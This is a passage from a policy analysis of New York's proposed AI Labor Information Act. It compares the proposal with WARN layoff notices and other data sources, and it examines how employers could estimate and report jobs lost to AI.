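NYSDOL already has much of what it needs to check whether the blank boxes are accurate. WARN rules require each notice to include the name, phone number and job title of every worker who will lose a job. The department could pick a few dozen notices from companies that were introducing AI, call some of the workers and ask who or what was doing their old work. If they mostly described lost contracts and closed offices, the blanks would look accurate. Workers might not know the full reason for the layoff, but they would often know whether the company had been testing software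 on their tasks. The department could also compare each notice with what the company told investors about the same layoff.

NYSDOL could test whether the problem is the form or employers' reluctance to disclose by replacing the box with a required answer of "yes", "partly", "no" or "don't know", and explaining what each one means. If companies started answering "partly", the old form was probably the problem. If they kept answering "no" while their former employees described training the software that replaced them, the problem would be that employers weren't being candid.

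Neither test would detect slower hiring. To detect it, the state would need to track the number of employees at companies that use AI and at similar companies that don't, including companies that have never filed a layoff notice.

### What the bill would fix

The bill would ask about some of the same job losses in a different way.

| | WARN notice | AI Labor Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Businesses with at least 50 employees, usually excluding part-timers | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded companies |
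| What triggers it | A large layoff, closing, relocation or cut in hours | Nothing; every covered business files each year |
| When | At least 90 days before the job losses | By March 1, for the previous calendar year |
| What it records about AI | Whether technology contributed, and which technology | Estimates of people who lost jobs or hours, people hired or given more hours, and positions left unfilled |
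| Partial causes | Unclear | Count |
| Details of affected workers | Names, contact details and job titles | None required |
| Promise that it is true | The signer must attest to it | None required |
| Maximum fine | $500 a day for failing to notify NYSDOL, with a cap | $500 a day for failing to report, with no cap |

The bill's biggest improvement is that employers would have to report even without a mass layoff. The bank that cut 200 jobs across a dozen departments would have to count those jobs, and a company that stopped replacing people who quit would have to count the empty positions.

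The bill would also collect numbers. If a company ticks the WARN box for a layoff of 300 people, the state learns that technology contributed, but not whether it affected 290 of the jobs or 10. The bill wouldn't fully solve this, because it sets no minimum for "in part", but it would settle whether partial causes count.

Companies might also be less reluctant to report displaced employees. Thousands of companies would report at the same time, and the state would publish combined figures, so a company that reported 12 displaced employees would not stand out as the first to admit it, provided the individual reports stay private.

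### What the bill would not fix

NYSDOL would still depend on the employer's own account. Like the WARN form, the bill does not define AI, and employers would still find it easiest to report zero. In some ways the department would find the bill's reports harder to check than the notices, because it would get an estimate of, for example, 40 displaced employees without names or job titles, and so would not know whom to call. To get the missing headcounts, it could borrow from the WARN rules, which require employers to give their total number of full-time and part-time workers in New York and at each affected site.

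The fines have a similar weakness. New York State Senate's *Section 860-H* (2014) allows fines of up to $500 a day under the WARN law for an employer that fails to notify NYSDOL, but the total cannot exceed the federal maximum for the same violation. Employers that don't warn their workers can also owe them back pay and benefits under New York State Senate's *Section 860-G*, which is the more serious threat. An employer can avoid the fine by paying workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. Neither penalty clearly applies to a company that files on time but leaves the technology box blank. The bill has the same gap for employers that report doubtful zeros, and it has no back-pay penalty to make employers take it seriously.

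The old notices could affect the new reports. Suppose a company filed a WARN notice for 100 workers in May 2026 and left the box blank. If it then reported in March 2027 that it had displaced those workers partly because of AI, it would give NYSDOL a reason to question a notice that its own representative had attested was true. The company could argue that it thought the box covered only layoffs caused mainly by technology. But its lawyers might prefer to report zero, so companies might be least candid about the largest layoffs.

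### Senator Cooney's alternative

Senator Jeremy Cooney, a Rochester Democrat, proposed writing the question into the WARN law itself with S8928, which he introduced on January 16, 2026, nine days after Hinchey introduced her bill. New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026) would require every notice to state whether the job losses resulted "in whole or in part" from AI or automation that had replaced workers or materially altered their duties. The employer would also estimate the percentage of positions affected and briefly describe the technology, as far as it knew.

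This would fix several problems with the box. Employers would know that they had to answer and that partial causes counted. The percentage would distinguish the layoff where AI affected 290 jobs from the one where it affected 10. NYSDOL would publish summaries every quarter, much sooner than under Hinchey's bill. But Cooney's bill would keep the WARN thresholds, so it would still miss small layoffs and unfilled positions. It also has no penalty specifically for a false statement.

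The most useful part, which Hinchey's bill lacks, was a two-year pilot program to evaluate whether employers were complying and whether their data was accurate. NYSDOL would have to report to the legislature within 90 days after the pilot ended, but the section creating the pilot would expire two years after the act took effect. Even if the department started the pilot on the first day, its duty to report would lapse before the report was due.

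The bill went to the Senate Labor Committee on the day Cooney introduced it, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and it appears to have stayed there. California has since added a similar requirement to its own WARN law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that amendment on September 30, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). New York's two-year legislative session ends in December, so a senator would have to reintroduce Cooney's bill in 2027 to revive it.

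## What do other sources show about AI and jobs?

Employers have blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the United States this year. When Gallup asked people who had lost their jobs, only 1% gave AI or automation as the main reason. In a survey of businesses in and around New York, 4% of the service firms that use AI had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months. Each figure is a percentage of something different, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Together they suggest that AI still causes a small share of all layoffs and has probably affected hiring more.

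### Announced layoffs

The estimate of almost 55,000 layoffs in Hinchey's memo matches a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help laid-off employees find new work. The firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives the exact number as 54,836. This year through November, employers had cited AI in 142,393 announced cuts, about 21% of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

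AI's share was only about 5% in the same months of 2025, but part of the increase comes from a drop in other cuts. Employers announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons through November, 41% fewer than a year earlier, when the federal government was cutting large numbers of workers. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

Challenger's researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Job cuts driven by AI may be underreported* (2025). They record the reason the employer gives and don't verify it. The filings include the layoff notices that states collect, though apparently no employer has cited AI in New York's notices.

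The count therefore depends heavily on what companies are willing to say. In the first half of 2025, Challenger attributed just 75 job cuts to AI and about 20,000 to other technology, often under the label "technological update". The firm suspected that some of the 20,000 were really AI cuts. In October 2025 alone, employers blamed AI for 31,039 cuts. AI did not improve enough in those few months to explain the increase. CPA Practice Advisor's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason* reports that many companies had avoided mentioning AI for fear of bad headlines, but that by late 2025 executives were presenting smaller staffs as a sign of efficiency. Some of the growth since then is probably real, since more companies now use AI, but Challenger's figures don't show how much.

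The monthly totals also vary widely. Employers cited AI in 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few big announcements can cause such swings. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, recorded that consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and that Ohio led all states with 15,790, up from 1,380. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble had just said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% and named AI among its reasons. Its plan probably accounts for most of both increases. If Challenger attributed the whole plan to AI, the plan would also account for most of November's AI total.

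Procter & Gamble gave itself until 2030 to make these cuts, so most of the jobs probably still exist. Some announced cuts never happen. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges and publishes notes on economic data, warns that Challenger's numbers may also include announcements that a company is eliminating open positions or dropping plans to hire.

The biggest limitation is that most layoffs are never announced. American employers laid off or fired 1.9 million people in March 2026, according to federal figures cited in James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. At that pace, employers would have laid off or fired about 21 million people from January through November. The 142,393 cuts blamed on AI would be about 0.7% of that total, even if all of them had already taken place.

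### What companies tell investors

Company statements can link AI to a specific number of job cuts at a named employer, which a national survey can't do. In February, Jack Dorsey said his financial technology company, Block, would go from around 10,000 employees to 6,000 because of AI tools, according to CBS News. The insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in cuts it announced in November.

Companies that announce AI layoffs are often predicting what AI will do. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that these companies usually say they expect AI to cover the work, and that it hasn't done so yet. "They're just hoping," he said, and he thought they were saying it because investors wanted to hear it. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the labor data company Revelio Labs, told CBS News that AI was partly an excuse for companies to close departments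 they no longer needed.

A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI rather than to have AI do the work. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those roles was going to AI. If a software company laid off 500 salespeople to afford more computing power, Challenger's firm might well attribute all 500 layoffs to AI. Under the New York bill, the company would have to decide whether those layoffs were "due in full or in part to use of artificial intelligence", and it could reasonably argue that buying computers isn't a use of AI that displaced a salesperson.

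Ronnie Walker, an economist at Goldman Sachs, reviewed third-quarter 2025 results and management commentary from nearly all S&P 500 companies. Those that had discussed AI in relation to their workforce had cut their job openings more sharply that year, according to Fortune (2025). AI's share of the layoffs that companies discussed had grown to just above 15%. Walker still found no relationship between AI exposure and jobs across the whole economy. The drop in openings is stronger evidence than company statements alone, but companies that were already planning to shrink may have been more inclined to mention AI.

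Federal securities rules generally require a public company to tell investors how many people it employs, if that matters to its business, but they don't require it to report how many jobs it cut because of AI. Private companies don't have to publish either number.

A company could also exaggerate AI's role to investors, who may take it as a sign of good management, and play it down to NYSDOL. If the two accounts differ, the one given to investors isn't necessarily more accurate.

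### What laid-off workers report

Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason in their own words. Only 1% mentioned AI or automation, James and Pendell reported in June. The two most common answers were organizational restructuring, at 15%, and budget and cost-cutting, at 11%, according to Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs*.

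Unlike a checklist, an open question doesn't suggest AI to workers as a reason for their layoff. But workers can only report what they know. If an insurer buys software that lets three people do the work of five, it will probably tell the two it lays off that it is restructuring their department. James and Pendell acknowledge that restructuring and cost-cutting may hide some of AI's influence. Asking only for the primary reason also leaves out layoffs in which AI was the second or third reason. New York's bill would count those layoffs.

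The sample is also small. Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 workers in February 2026, but only 660 of them were unemployed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026). One percent of 660 is six or seven people, so the true share could easily be 0.5% or 2%, but it could not plausibly be 21%.

Much of the apparent conflict between Gallup's result and Challenger's count disappears when both are measured against all layoffs and firings. The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* described the conflict as a disconnect between workers and executives. Most of Gallup's respondents had lost their jobs in the year before the survey, when employers publicly blamed AI for about 60,000 cuts. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 20 million layoffs and firings in a normal year. On this basis, workers blamed AI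 slightly more often than employers did, though with so few respondents the difference may be chance. Challenger's percentage is high because it covers only announced cuts, and the large companies that make most of the announcements are the most likely to talk about AI.

Gallup also found that AI may affect who loses a job. Among people who worked in technology, the predicted chance of having been laid off was about 6% for those who used AI at least monthly and 18% for those who used it less. Gallup's comparison can't show whether using AI protects workers or whether employers keep the kind of people who tend to pick up new tools anyway. If a company dismissed a programmer for refusing to use AI and hired one who would use it, the number of jobs would stay the same, but New York might record one displaced employee and one new hire.

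### What employers report

The best evidence on New York comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has asked businesses in its region about AI every August since 2024. This year, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers had used AI in the previous six months, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The bank didn't count firms that used AI only to look things up.

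The survey also asked AI users how they had changed their workforce as a result, and the questions are close to the ones in New York's bill:

| Change because of AI in the past six months | Service firms using AI | Manufacturers using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 4% | None |
| Hired fewer people than they otherwise would have | About 15% | A handful |
| Hired more people | About 13% | None |
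| Retrained workers | Just over a third | More than 20% |

Layoffs are rare in these results, but 4% of service firms that use AI reported them, up from 1% last year. About three-fifths of service firms use AI, so this is roughly one in forty of all service firms. Reduced hiring was almost four times as common as layoffs, which supports the sponsors' decision to ask about unfilled positions. However, the Fed's question also covers new jobs that firms decided not to create, which the bill would miss.

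These are percentages of firms, so they don't show how many jobs were involved. A dentist who let one receptionist go counts as much as a bank that dismissed 2,000 people. The region could have lost a lot of jobs even though the 15% and the 13% are close, for example if each firm in the first group left 50 jobs empty and each firm in the second hired one AI specialist.

Employers have also been poor at predicting their own layoffs. In 2025, 13% of the service firms that used AI expected it to lead to layoffs in the next six months, according to Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn’t rapidly replacing jobs yet*. About as many expected this in 2024, but only 1% reported any such layoffs in the 2025 survey. The Fed asks once a year, so the six-month periods don't line up exactly, but the gap is large enough that such forecasts deserve little weight. The sponsors were probably right to drop the forecast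 of future displacement from their earlier bill.

Some service firms in the region reported AI layoffs in a survey that doesn't identify them, but none appears to have reported any on New York's layoff notices. The layoffs in the survey may have been too small to require a notice, or the firms may have been more candid because their answers couldn't be traced to them. If candor explains the difference, New York would get better answers by promising to keep employers' reports private.

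The Census Bureau runs a much larger survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, with a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. It publishes results every two weeks, including breakdowns by state, industry and business size. The survey asks whether a business uses AI and whether its number of employees has gone up or down. It doesn't routinely ask whether AI caused the change, but extra questions in the winter of 2023–24 covered this. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) found that few businesses using AI had reduced employment because of it. Only about one business in twenty used AI at the time, so that result is weak evidence about 2026.

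### Payroll records

Researchers can avoid relying on what people choose to say by looking at employment data. The overall numbers aren't much help. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, said that claims of AI replacing workers on a mass scale didn't match the labor data, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). But because totals can hide a large drop in a few occupations, economists compare jobs where AI can do much of the work with jobs where it can't.

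The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025), found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service. From late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to July 2025, employment in these occupations fell 6% among 22- to 25-year-olds and rose by 6% to 9% among older workers. The study used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and ranked occupations' exposure by how much of the work a language model could help with.

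The economists then compared exposed and less exposed young workers at the same company in the same month. If a bank freezes hiring because interest rates have gone up, the freeze affects both its young programmers and its young security guards, so it mostly has little effect on the comparison. The remaining difference was a 13% relative decline for the exposed workers, which doesn't mean that 13% of their jobs disappeared. If a company started with 100 young workers in its most exposed jobs and 100 in its least exposed jobs, and the least exposed group grew to 110, a 13% relative decline would leave the most exposed group at about 96.

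Something other than AI could still have caused job losses in the exposed occupations in particular. Technology companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and a change in federal tax law made software development more expensive from 2022. The pattern remained when the economists excluded technology companies and computer jobs, which weakens these explanations but doesn't rule them out. The decline also began when few companies were making serious use of language models. AI still seems likely to be at least part of the cause, because the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use it to automate tasks.

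By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark through 2024 in any of the 11 exposed occupations it studied, and it ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. It compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. The workers had saved only about 3% of their time, which may explain why their pay and hours changed so little.

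The Danish study's big strength is that the economists knew who was using AI. The American study used occupation as a proxy, so a young programmer at a company that had banned chatbots counted as highly exposed. But the Danish results mostly concern people who already had these jobs, so they largely leave out graduates who were never hired. Both studies could be right if companies have kept their existing staff and hired fewer beginners. That would also fit the New York Fed's survey, though the Fed's economists describe research showing a significant effect on entry-level workers as an exception to the general finding of limited effects.

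Neither study covers 2026, and AI has become much more capable since they ended. The weaker hiring that Goldman Sachs found in a few industries in August 2026 is modest evidence that the effect is growing.

### One insurer in six sets of figures

Suppose an insurance company has 2,000 employees in one Manhattan office. In 2026 it starts using AI to process claims and lays off 40 clerks. Another 60 people quit and it doesn't replace them. It also hires ten engineers to run the new system, and it makes no public announcement about any of this. The measurements would record very different things, even if everyone answered honestly:

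| Measurement | What it would probably record |
|---|---|
| Count of announced layoffs | Nothing |
| New York layoff notices | Nothing, because the 40 clerks are too few to require one |
| National survey of laid-off workers | Nothing, unless one of the 40 happened to be in the sample, and she might answer "restructuring" |
| New York Fed survey | If the insurer was in the sample, one firm that laid off workers and changed its hiring |
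| Payroll records | 90 fewer employees, with no reason given |
| AI Labor Information Act | 40 employees displaced, 10 hired and 60 positions unfilled |

Suppose a rival insurer makes no changes in 2026 but announces that AI will let it cut 1,000 jobs by 2030. Challenger would add 1,000 to its 2026 count, while the payroll records would show no change. The rival would have nothing to report under the New York bill until it started cutting jobs.

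### What is missing for New York

According to Challenger, New York employers announced 5,334 job cuts in November, down 73% from a year earlier. But that total includes cuts made for any reason, not only AI, and some of the jobs may be outside New York. Challenger's very large November total for Ohio suggests that it sometimes assigns a company's cuts to the state where the company has its headquarters, since Procter & Gamble is based in Ohio but has plants in many states. If so, a Manhattan bank that closed an office in Texas might add to New York's total.

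The New York Fed comes closer, but its results combine New York with northern New Jersey. Its *Business Leaders Survey*, which covers service firms, also includes southwestern Connecticut, while its manufacturing survey covers only New York State. The bank divides its results on AI and staffing into services and manufacturing, so hospitals and advertising agencies are in the same group. The results don't show whether AI is affecting call centers in Buffalo, or whether small firms are cutting more jobs than large ones.

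The Census survey has the breakdowns needed for New York but doesn't regularly collect data on jobs lost to AI. ADP's records could in principle show what is happening to young programmers in New York City, but they belong to a private company and cover only its clients.

NYSDOL already has better employment data than any of these sources. Nearly every employer in the state files quarterly payroll reports for unemployment insurance, which the department can use to count jobs by industry, county and size of employer. If insurers in Albany County employed 300 fewer people than a year earlier, the department could see the drop but not whether the cause was AI, a merger or a bad year for insurance. It would have to rely on employers to explain the drop, and they may not know the cause either.

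## Can an employer tell how many jobs AI has cost?

An employer can sometimes tell. A company that closes its call center because a chatbot now answers the phones can count the lost jobs with some confidence. But to work out how much of a change in staffing AI caused, most employers would have to estimate how many people they would employ today if they had never used AI, and nobody can observe that number. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six federal bills by the AI policy institute GovAI, treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

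### The missing comparison

Oracle, the software company, told investors in June 2026 that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. In the same filing, it said that adopting AI had led to staff cuts, according to the National Law Review. Those statements don't show how much of the 21,000 drop AI caused. To work that out, Oracle would need to know how many people it would have employed without AI. It can't use the previous year's headcount, because its sales, budgets and plans would have changed over the year anyway.

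"Without AI" can also mean either that no company has AI or that only the reporting employer lacks it. Suppose an insurer with 500 employees uses AI to cut 50 jobs and lower its prices. If no insurer had AI, it might still employ all 500, so AI eliminated 50 jobs. But if its rivals had AI and it didn't, it might have lost customers and cut 80 jobs, so adopting AI saved 30. David Kertai (2025) made a similar point against a federal reporting bill in *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion*, arguing that companies that don't adopt new technology also lose jobs if they can't compete. In New York, the insurer would probably report 50, since those are the people its AI displaced, even though its managers might sincerely believe that AI had saved jobs.

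AI and the other causes of layoffs also affect each other. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale told Fortune (2026) that AI's next big test in the labor market would be a recession, which would give companies a reason to adopt it widely. She compared this to the Napoleonic Wars, when trade restrictions pushed mill owners to quickly buy machines that displaced workers. If a bank loses business in a recession, buys AI to save money and then lays off 100 people, it could attribute the layoffs to either the recession or AI, because the recession led it to buy the AI and the AI made the layoffs possible.

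Economists usually deal with the missing comparison by comparing groups that use AI to different degrees, before and after it arrives. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, used a method of this kind to check workers' fears against what had happened. The average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Liya Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, cited the study among several that have found little change in total employment. Palagashvili is a labor economist at the Mercatus Center, a research group that favors free markets.

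These studies estimate averages across many workers or companies. An accounting firm in Albany can't use them to determine whether it let two people go because of AI. A large employer can sometimes create its own comparison. A bank could, for example, give AI tools to 50 of its 100 branches a year before the others. Most companies don't introduce software this way, and a company with one office has no branches to compare.

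### One company, three answers

Suppose a company that sells machine parts adopts a customer service chatbot in the same year that it loses a lot of orders. It lays off 18 people. Its managers work out that the lost orders alone would have led to 12 of those layoffs. The company also cuts the hours of 30 other people from 40 a week to 32, solely because of AI.

The number it should report depends on what "due to AI" means:

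| Meaning of "due to AI" | People laid off | People with shorter hours | Total on the report's first line | Equivalent in full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributed to the change | 18 | 30 | 48 | 24 |
| The change would not have happened without AI | 6 | 30 | 36 | 12 |
| AI was the main cause | 0 | 30 | 30 | 6 |

The last column is much smaller because 30 people each lost eight hours a week, which adds up to 240 hours, or six full-time jobs. The bottom row includes no layoffs because the company made one decision about all 18 people, and lost orders were the bigger reason for it.

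The bill's phrase "in full or in part" takes the broadest meaning, so the company would report 48. Reading that figure as a count of lost jobs would greatly overstate the losses, because 30 of those people still work at the company. If the company also decided not to refill the other 18 jobs, it could list them again as unfilled positions. Adding the two figures would then give 66, although AI had eliminated the equivalent of only 12 full-time jobs that would otherwise still exist. The federal bill that Kertai criticized is narrower in places and would count unfilled vacancies only if the reasons were "substantially related" to AI, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026).

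Legislators presumably want to know what difference AI made, which is the meaning in the middle row. But the broad meaning is easier to apply, since a manager only has to know whether AI played a part. It would also cover some job losses that employers attribute to something else, such as a restructuring that AI made possible. According to the National Law Review, the bill's advocates want to address this kind of underreporting.

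The middle row also depends heavily on the managers' estimate that 12 jobs were lost because orders fell. They might have taken 20% of a department of 60 people because orders fell by 20%. But perhaps the company would have kept a few of those 12 people in the hope that orders would recover, and only nine jobs were lost for that reason. AI would then account for nine lost jobs instead of six. Because the company calculates AI's share by subtraction, a 25% error in the estimate for lost orders would produce a 50% error in the estimate for AI.

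Causes can also overlap. Suppose the chatbot alone would have eliminated 10 of the 18 jobs, and the drop in orders alone would have eliminated 12. That adds up to 22, so either cause would have eliminated four of the jobs. Without the chatbot, the company would have kept six people, so only six job losses "would not have happened without AI." That count leaves out the four overlapping jobs, even though AI was enough to eliminate them. The company could split those four evenly between the two causes and report eight, but nothing in its records would make eight more correct than six or 10.

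### Tools that help people work

Kertai is a research assistant at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally supports the adoption of new technology. He told the National Law Review that AI's role in job cuts is ambiguous except in cases such as chatbots replacing customer support agents, because most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them. He expects inconsistent data because the New York bill doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of tool.

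He is probably right that the clear cases are a minority. In a national survey that Palagashvili cited, 44% of the businesses using AI used it to help workers do their jobs, while 10% used it to replace tasks and 11% to create new ones. More than 95% reported no change in their total number of employees.

A tool that helps workers can still lead to job losses. Suppose an agency employs ten writers, and AI makes each of them 25% more productive. Eight writers could now do the same amount of work. If clients want 25% more writing, the agency can keep all ten. If they don't, it may let two go, and a report that excluded tools that help workers would leave out those two lost jobs. Distinguishing these tools from ones that replace workers is more useful for planning retraining, since the eight remaining writers may need new skills.

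Kertai's concern about tracing the cause is harder to answer. Suppose one of the ten writers quits in March and another in October, and their manager replaces neither because the team seems to be coping. The manager may never have asked whether AI was the reason, and the company might not even know that its writers use it. The company could then report in good faith that it left no positions unfilled because of AI. *Getting AI’s Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* (Kertai, 2026) points out that employees often start using public AI tools before their employers formally adopt any, so data from companies alone may significantly understate AI use.

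Kertai wants the government to commission studies and expand existing surveys, including surveys of workers, instead of adding new reporting requirements. He would ask which tasks AI automates, who has access to it and whether a company is running a small trial or using it everywhere. These questions are easier to answer than the bill's, and the answers could show changes in people's work before any jobs disappear. They wouldn't show how many jobs AI had eliminated, but researchers could combine them with employment records to estimate the number.

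His argument that the federal bill's reports would duplicate existing data is weaker. The government counts layoffs and hires, but its monthly and quarterly job counts don't show why employment changed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026).

### Totals that mislead

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas's law school who works on AI policy, told the National Law Review that without a standard way of measuring AI's effects, "the aggregated information" NYSDOL compiles "may lead lawmakers to draw faulty conclusions." He thinks the risk is worse because AI changes so much within a single reporting year.

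Suppose AI costs New York's banks 1,000 jobs and its hospitals another 1,000. The banks' lawyers count every layoff in which AI played any part and report 4,000. The hospitals' lawyers count only the layoffs that AI mainly caused and report 500. Legislators would conclude that AI had cost eight times as many jobs in banking, and they might send most of the retraining money there. Collecting reports from more banks and hospitals wouldn't help, because errors mostly cancel out in a large total only when some employers in an industry guess too high and others too low, and here the whole industry errs in the same direction.

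Frazier is open to collecting data from companies. In written testimony to a US House committee, Frazier (2026) urged Congress to gather more information on how businesses of all sizes adopt AI. He wanted agencies to use standard forms and definitions, companies to have a chance to correct mistakes, and the requirement to expire unless Congress renewed it. New York's bill provides for standard forms and a 90-day cure period, but it doesn't define its key terms or set an expiration date. NYSDOL could address much of his criticism by writing clear definitions itself.

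A total of employers' reports can mislead even if every employer answers accurately. From 2004 to 2011, employers conducting mass layoffs told the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics that they laid off an average of 11,000 workers a year because work was moving abroad. The Congressional Research Service noted that later studies, which compared industries facing more and less import competition, linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year.

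The two figures measure different things. The Bureau asked only about layoffs that led to at least 50 unemployment claims, which explains some of the gap. But a furniture factory that closed because stores had switched to Chinese suppliers would have reported a lack of orders, since it hadn't moved any work abroad. Similarly, a design studio that loses its clients to a rival using AI may see only falling sales. Legislators who had relied on employers' answers in 2011 would have thought foreign competition was a fairly small problem, and New York's reports could lead today's legislators to make the same mistake about AI.

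### Does imperfect data beat none?

The bill's supporters want what the New York State Senate's August press release called "a recurring dataset", which would show how AI's effects change from year to year. Employers' reports could show those changes even if the numbers were wrong, as long as the errors stayed about the same each year.

The following invented figures show when they would:

| | Jobs AI cost, year 1 to year 2 | Share that employers report | Reported total |
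|---|---|---|---|
| Steady errors | 10,000 to 15,000 | 50% both years | 5,000 to 7,500 |
| Employers become more candid | 10,000 both years | 50%, then 75% | 5,000 to 7,500 |
| Employers become less candid | 10,000 to 15,000 | 50%, then 33% | About 5,000 both years |

When errors are steady, the reports miss half the losses but correctly show that losses grew by 50%. In the middle row, the reports show the same growth even though the only change was that employers became more open. Legislators who saw only the totals couldn't tell the two situations apart.

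The errors in New York's reports would probably vary from year to year. The bill's phrase "in part" will apply to more layoffs as AI spreads, whether or not AI eliminates more jobs. Suppose AI eliminates 5,000 jobs every year, but the number of layoffs in which it plays a small part rises from 10,000 to 40,000 as more departments start using it. Employers who followed the bill's wording exactly would report four times as many displaced workers. This could happen quickly, since the share of service firms using AI grew by about half in a year in the New York Fed's survey.

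Changes to the questions could also create a false trend. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it "in any business function". The share answering yes rose from 10% to 17%. Palagashvili told senators that this was a change in measurement, not "a sudden month of economic transformation." NYSDOL could cause a similar jump if it rewrote its form after a confusing first year. Giving some employers the old form and others the new one for a year would show how much of any change came from the wording.

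Some comparisons would be more reliable than the yearly totals. If employers understated layoffs and unfilled positions by about the same proportion, the reports would still show which was more common. That assumption is a little doubtful, because a layoff is more embarrassing to admit than an unfilled position. NYSDOL could also follow the same companies from one year to the next, so that adding newly covered businesses didn't look like a rise in job losses.

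On balance, the supporters are right that a flawed series of figures could be useful, but only if the department kept its main questions the same for several years and checked the answers against other records. A single year's total would be a poor basis for deciding where to spend retraining money, and it could do more harm than having no count if legislators treated it as accurate.

### Reasons to report too little or too much

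The Congressional Research Service noted that employers may understate AI's effects to avoid opposition from their staff or because they fear a tax on AI. That fear has a basis in New York, where Hinchey proposed such a tax in 2024 and 2025. Reporting zero would also save time, since it takes no analysis.

Kertai opposed the federal bill, arguing that no company wants to be on a public list of AI layoffs and that some might adopt less AI to stay off it. New York plans to publish totals instead of a list of companies, which should reduce the stigma. A company also seems unlikely to give up large savings from AI to avoid a number on a government form. It would be more likely to report a lower estimate, which would cost it nothing.

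Companies sometimes have the opposite incentive. "AI-washing" means blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes, such as slow sales or earlier over-hiring, to look innovative. Peter Cappelli, the University of Pennsylvania professor, told Fortune about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share price and never carried out. Investors eventually noticed and stopped rewarding the announcements.

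A listed company that has exaggerated AI's effect on jobs to impress investors might repeat the exaggeration in its report to NYSDOL, even if investors never see that report. If it had publicly credited AI with replacing 500 people, it would find it awkward to tell the state that the number was 20. Cautious lawyers could also inflate the numbers. If they can't rule out that AI played a part in a layoff, they may tell the company to count it, because the bill has no penalty for reporting too many.

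Listed companies may overstate how many jobs they have lost to AI to impress the stock market, while private companies don't have that incentive and may understate their losses. NYSDOL's yearly summary would have to compare businesses by size. Since listed companies tend to be larger, the summary might show AI affecting large employers more simply because they had different incentives when reporting.

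### What better forms could fix

NYSDOL would have to collect the bill's broad count, but it could use its power to add reporting requirements to ask for narrower counts too. For example, it could ask employers, "If you had not used AI this year and everything else had been the same, how many of these people would still work for you?" This would make clear that "without AI" means without the employer's own AI, so employers would all be estimating the same thing, though they would still have to guess.

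With separate lines, the machine parts company could report:

- 18 people laid off in decisions in which AI played a part
- 6 of them who would still have their jobs without it, with a likely range of 3 to 9
- 30 people who lost a combined 240 hours a week because of AI
- no unfilled positions apart from those of the people it laid off

This adds only a few numbers to what the bill requires, and nobody could mistake them for 48 or 66 lost jobs. The range would also show NYSDOL how unsure the company was. If most employers gave ranges this wide, the department could say so in its summary instead of publishing a total that looked exact. The department should also let employers answer "don't know", because a blank or a zero would hide the uncertainty.

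The form would need definitions of AI and displacement, with examples. At the Senate hearing where Palagashvili testified, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples", according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). NYSDOL could test its definitions by asking 50 employers to fill in the form for the same invented company. If their answers ranged from 6 to 48 jobs, the department would need to rewrite the instructions before sending them to other employers.

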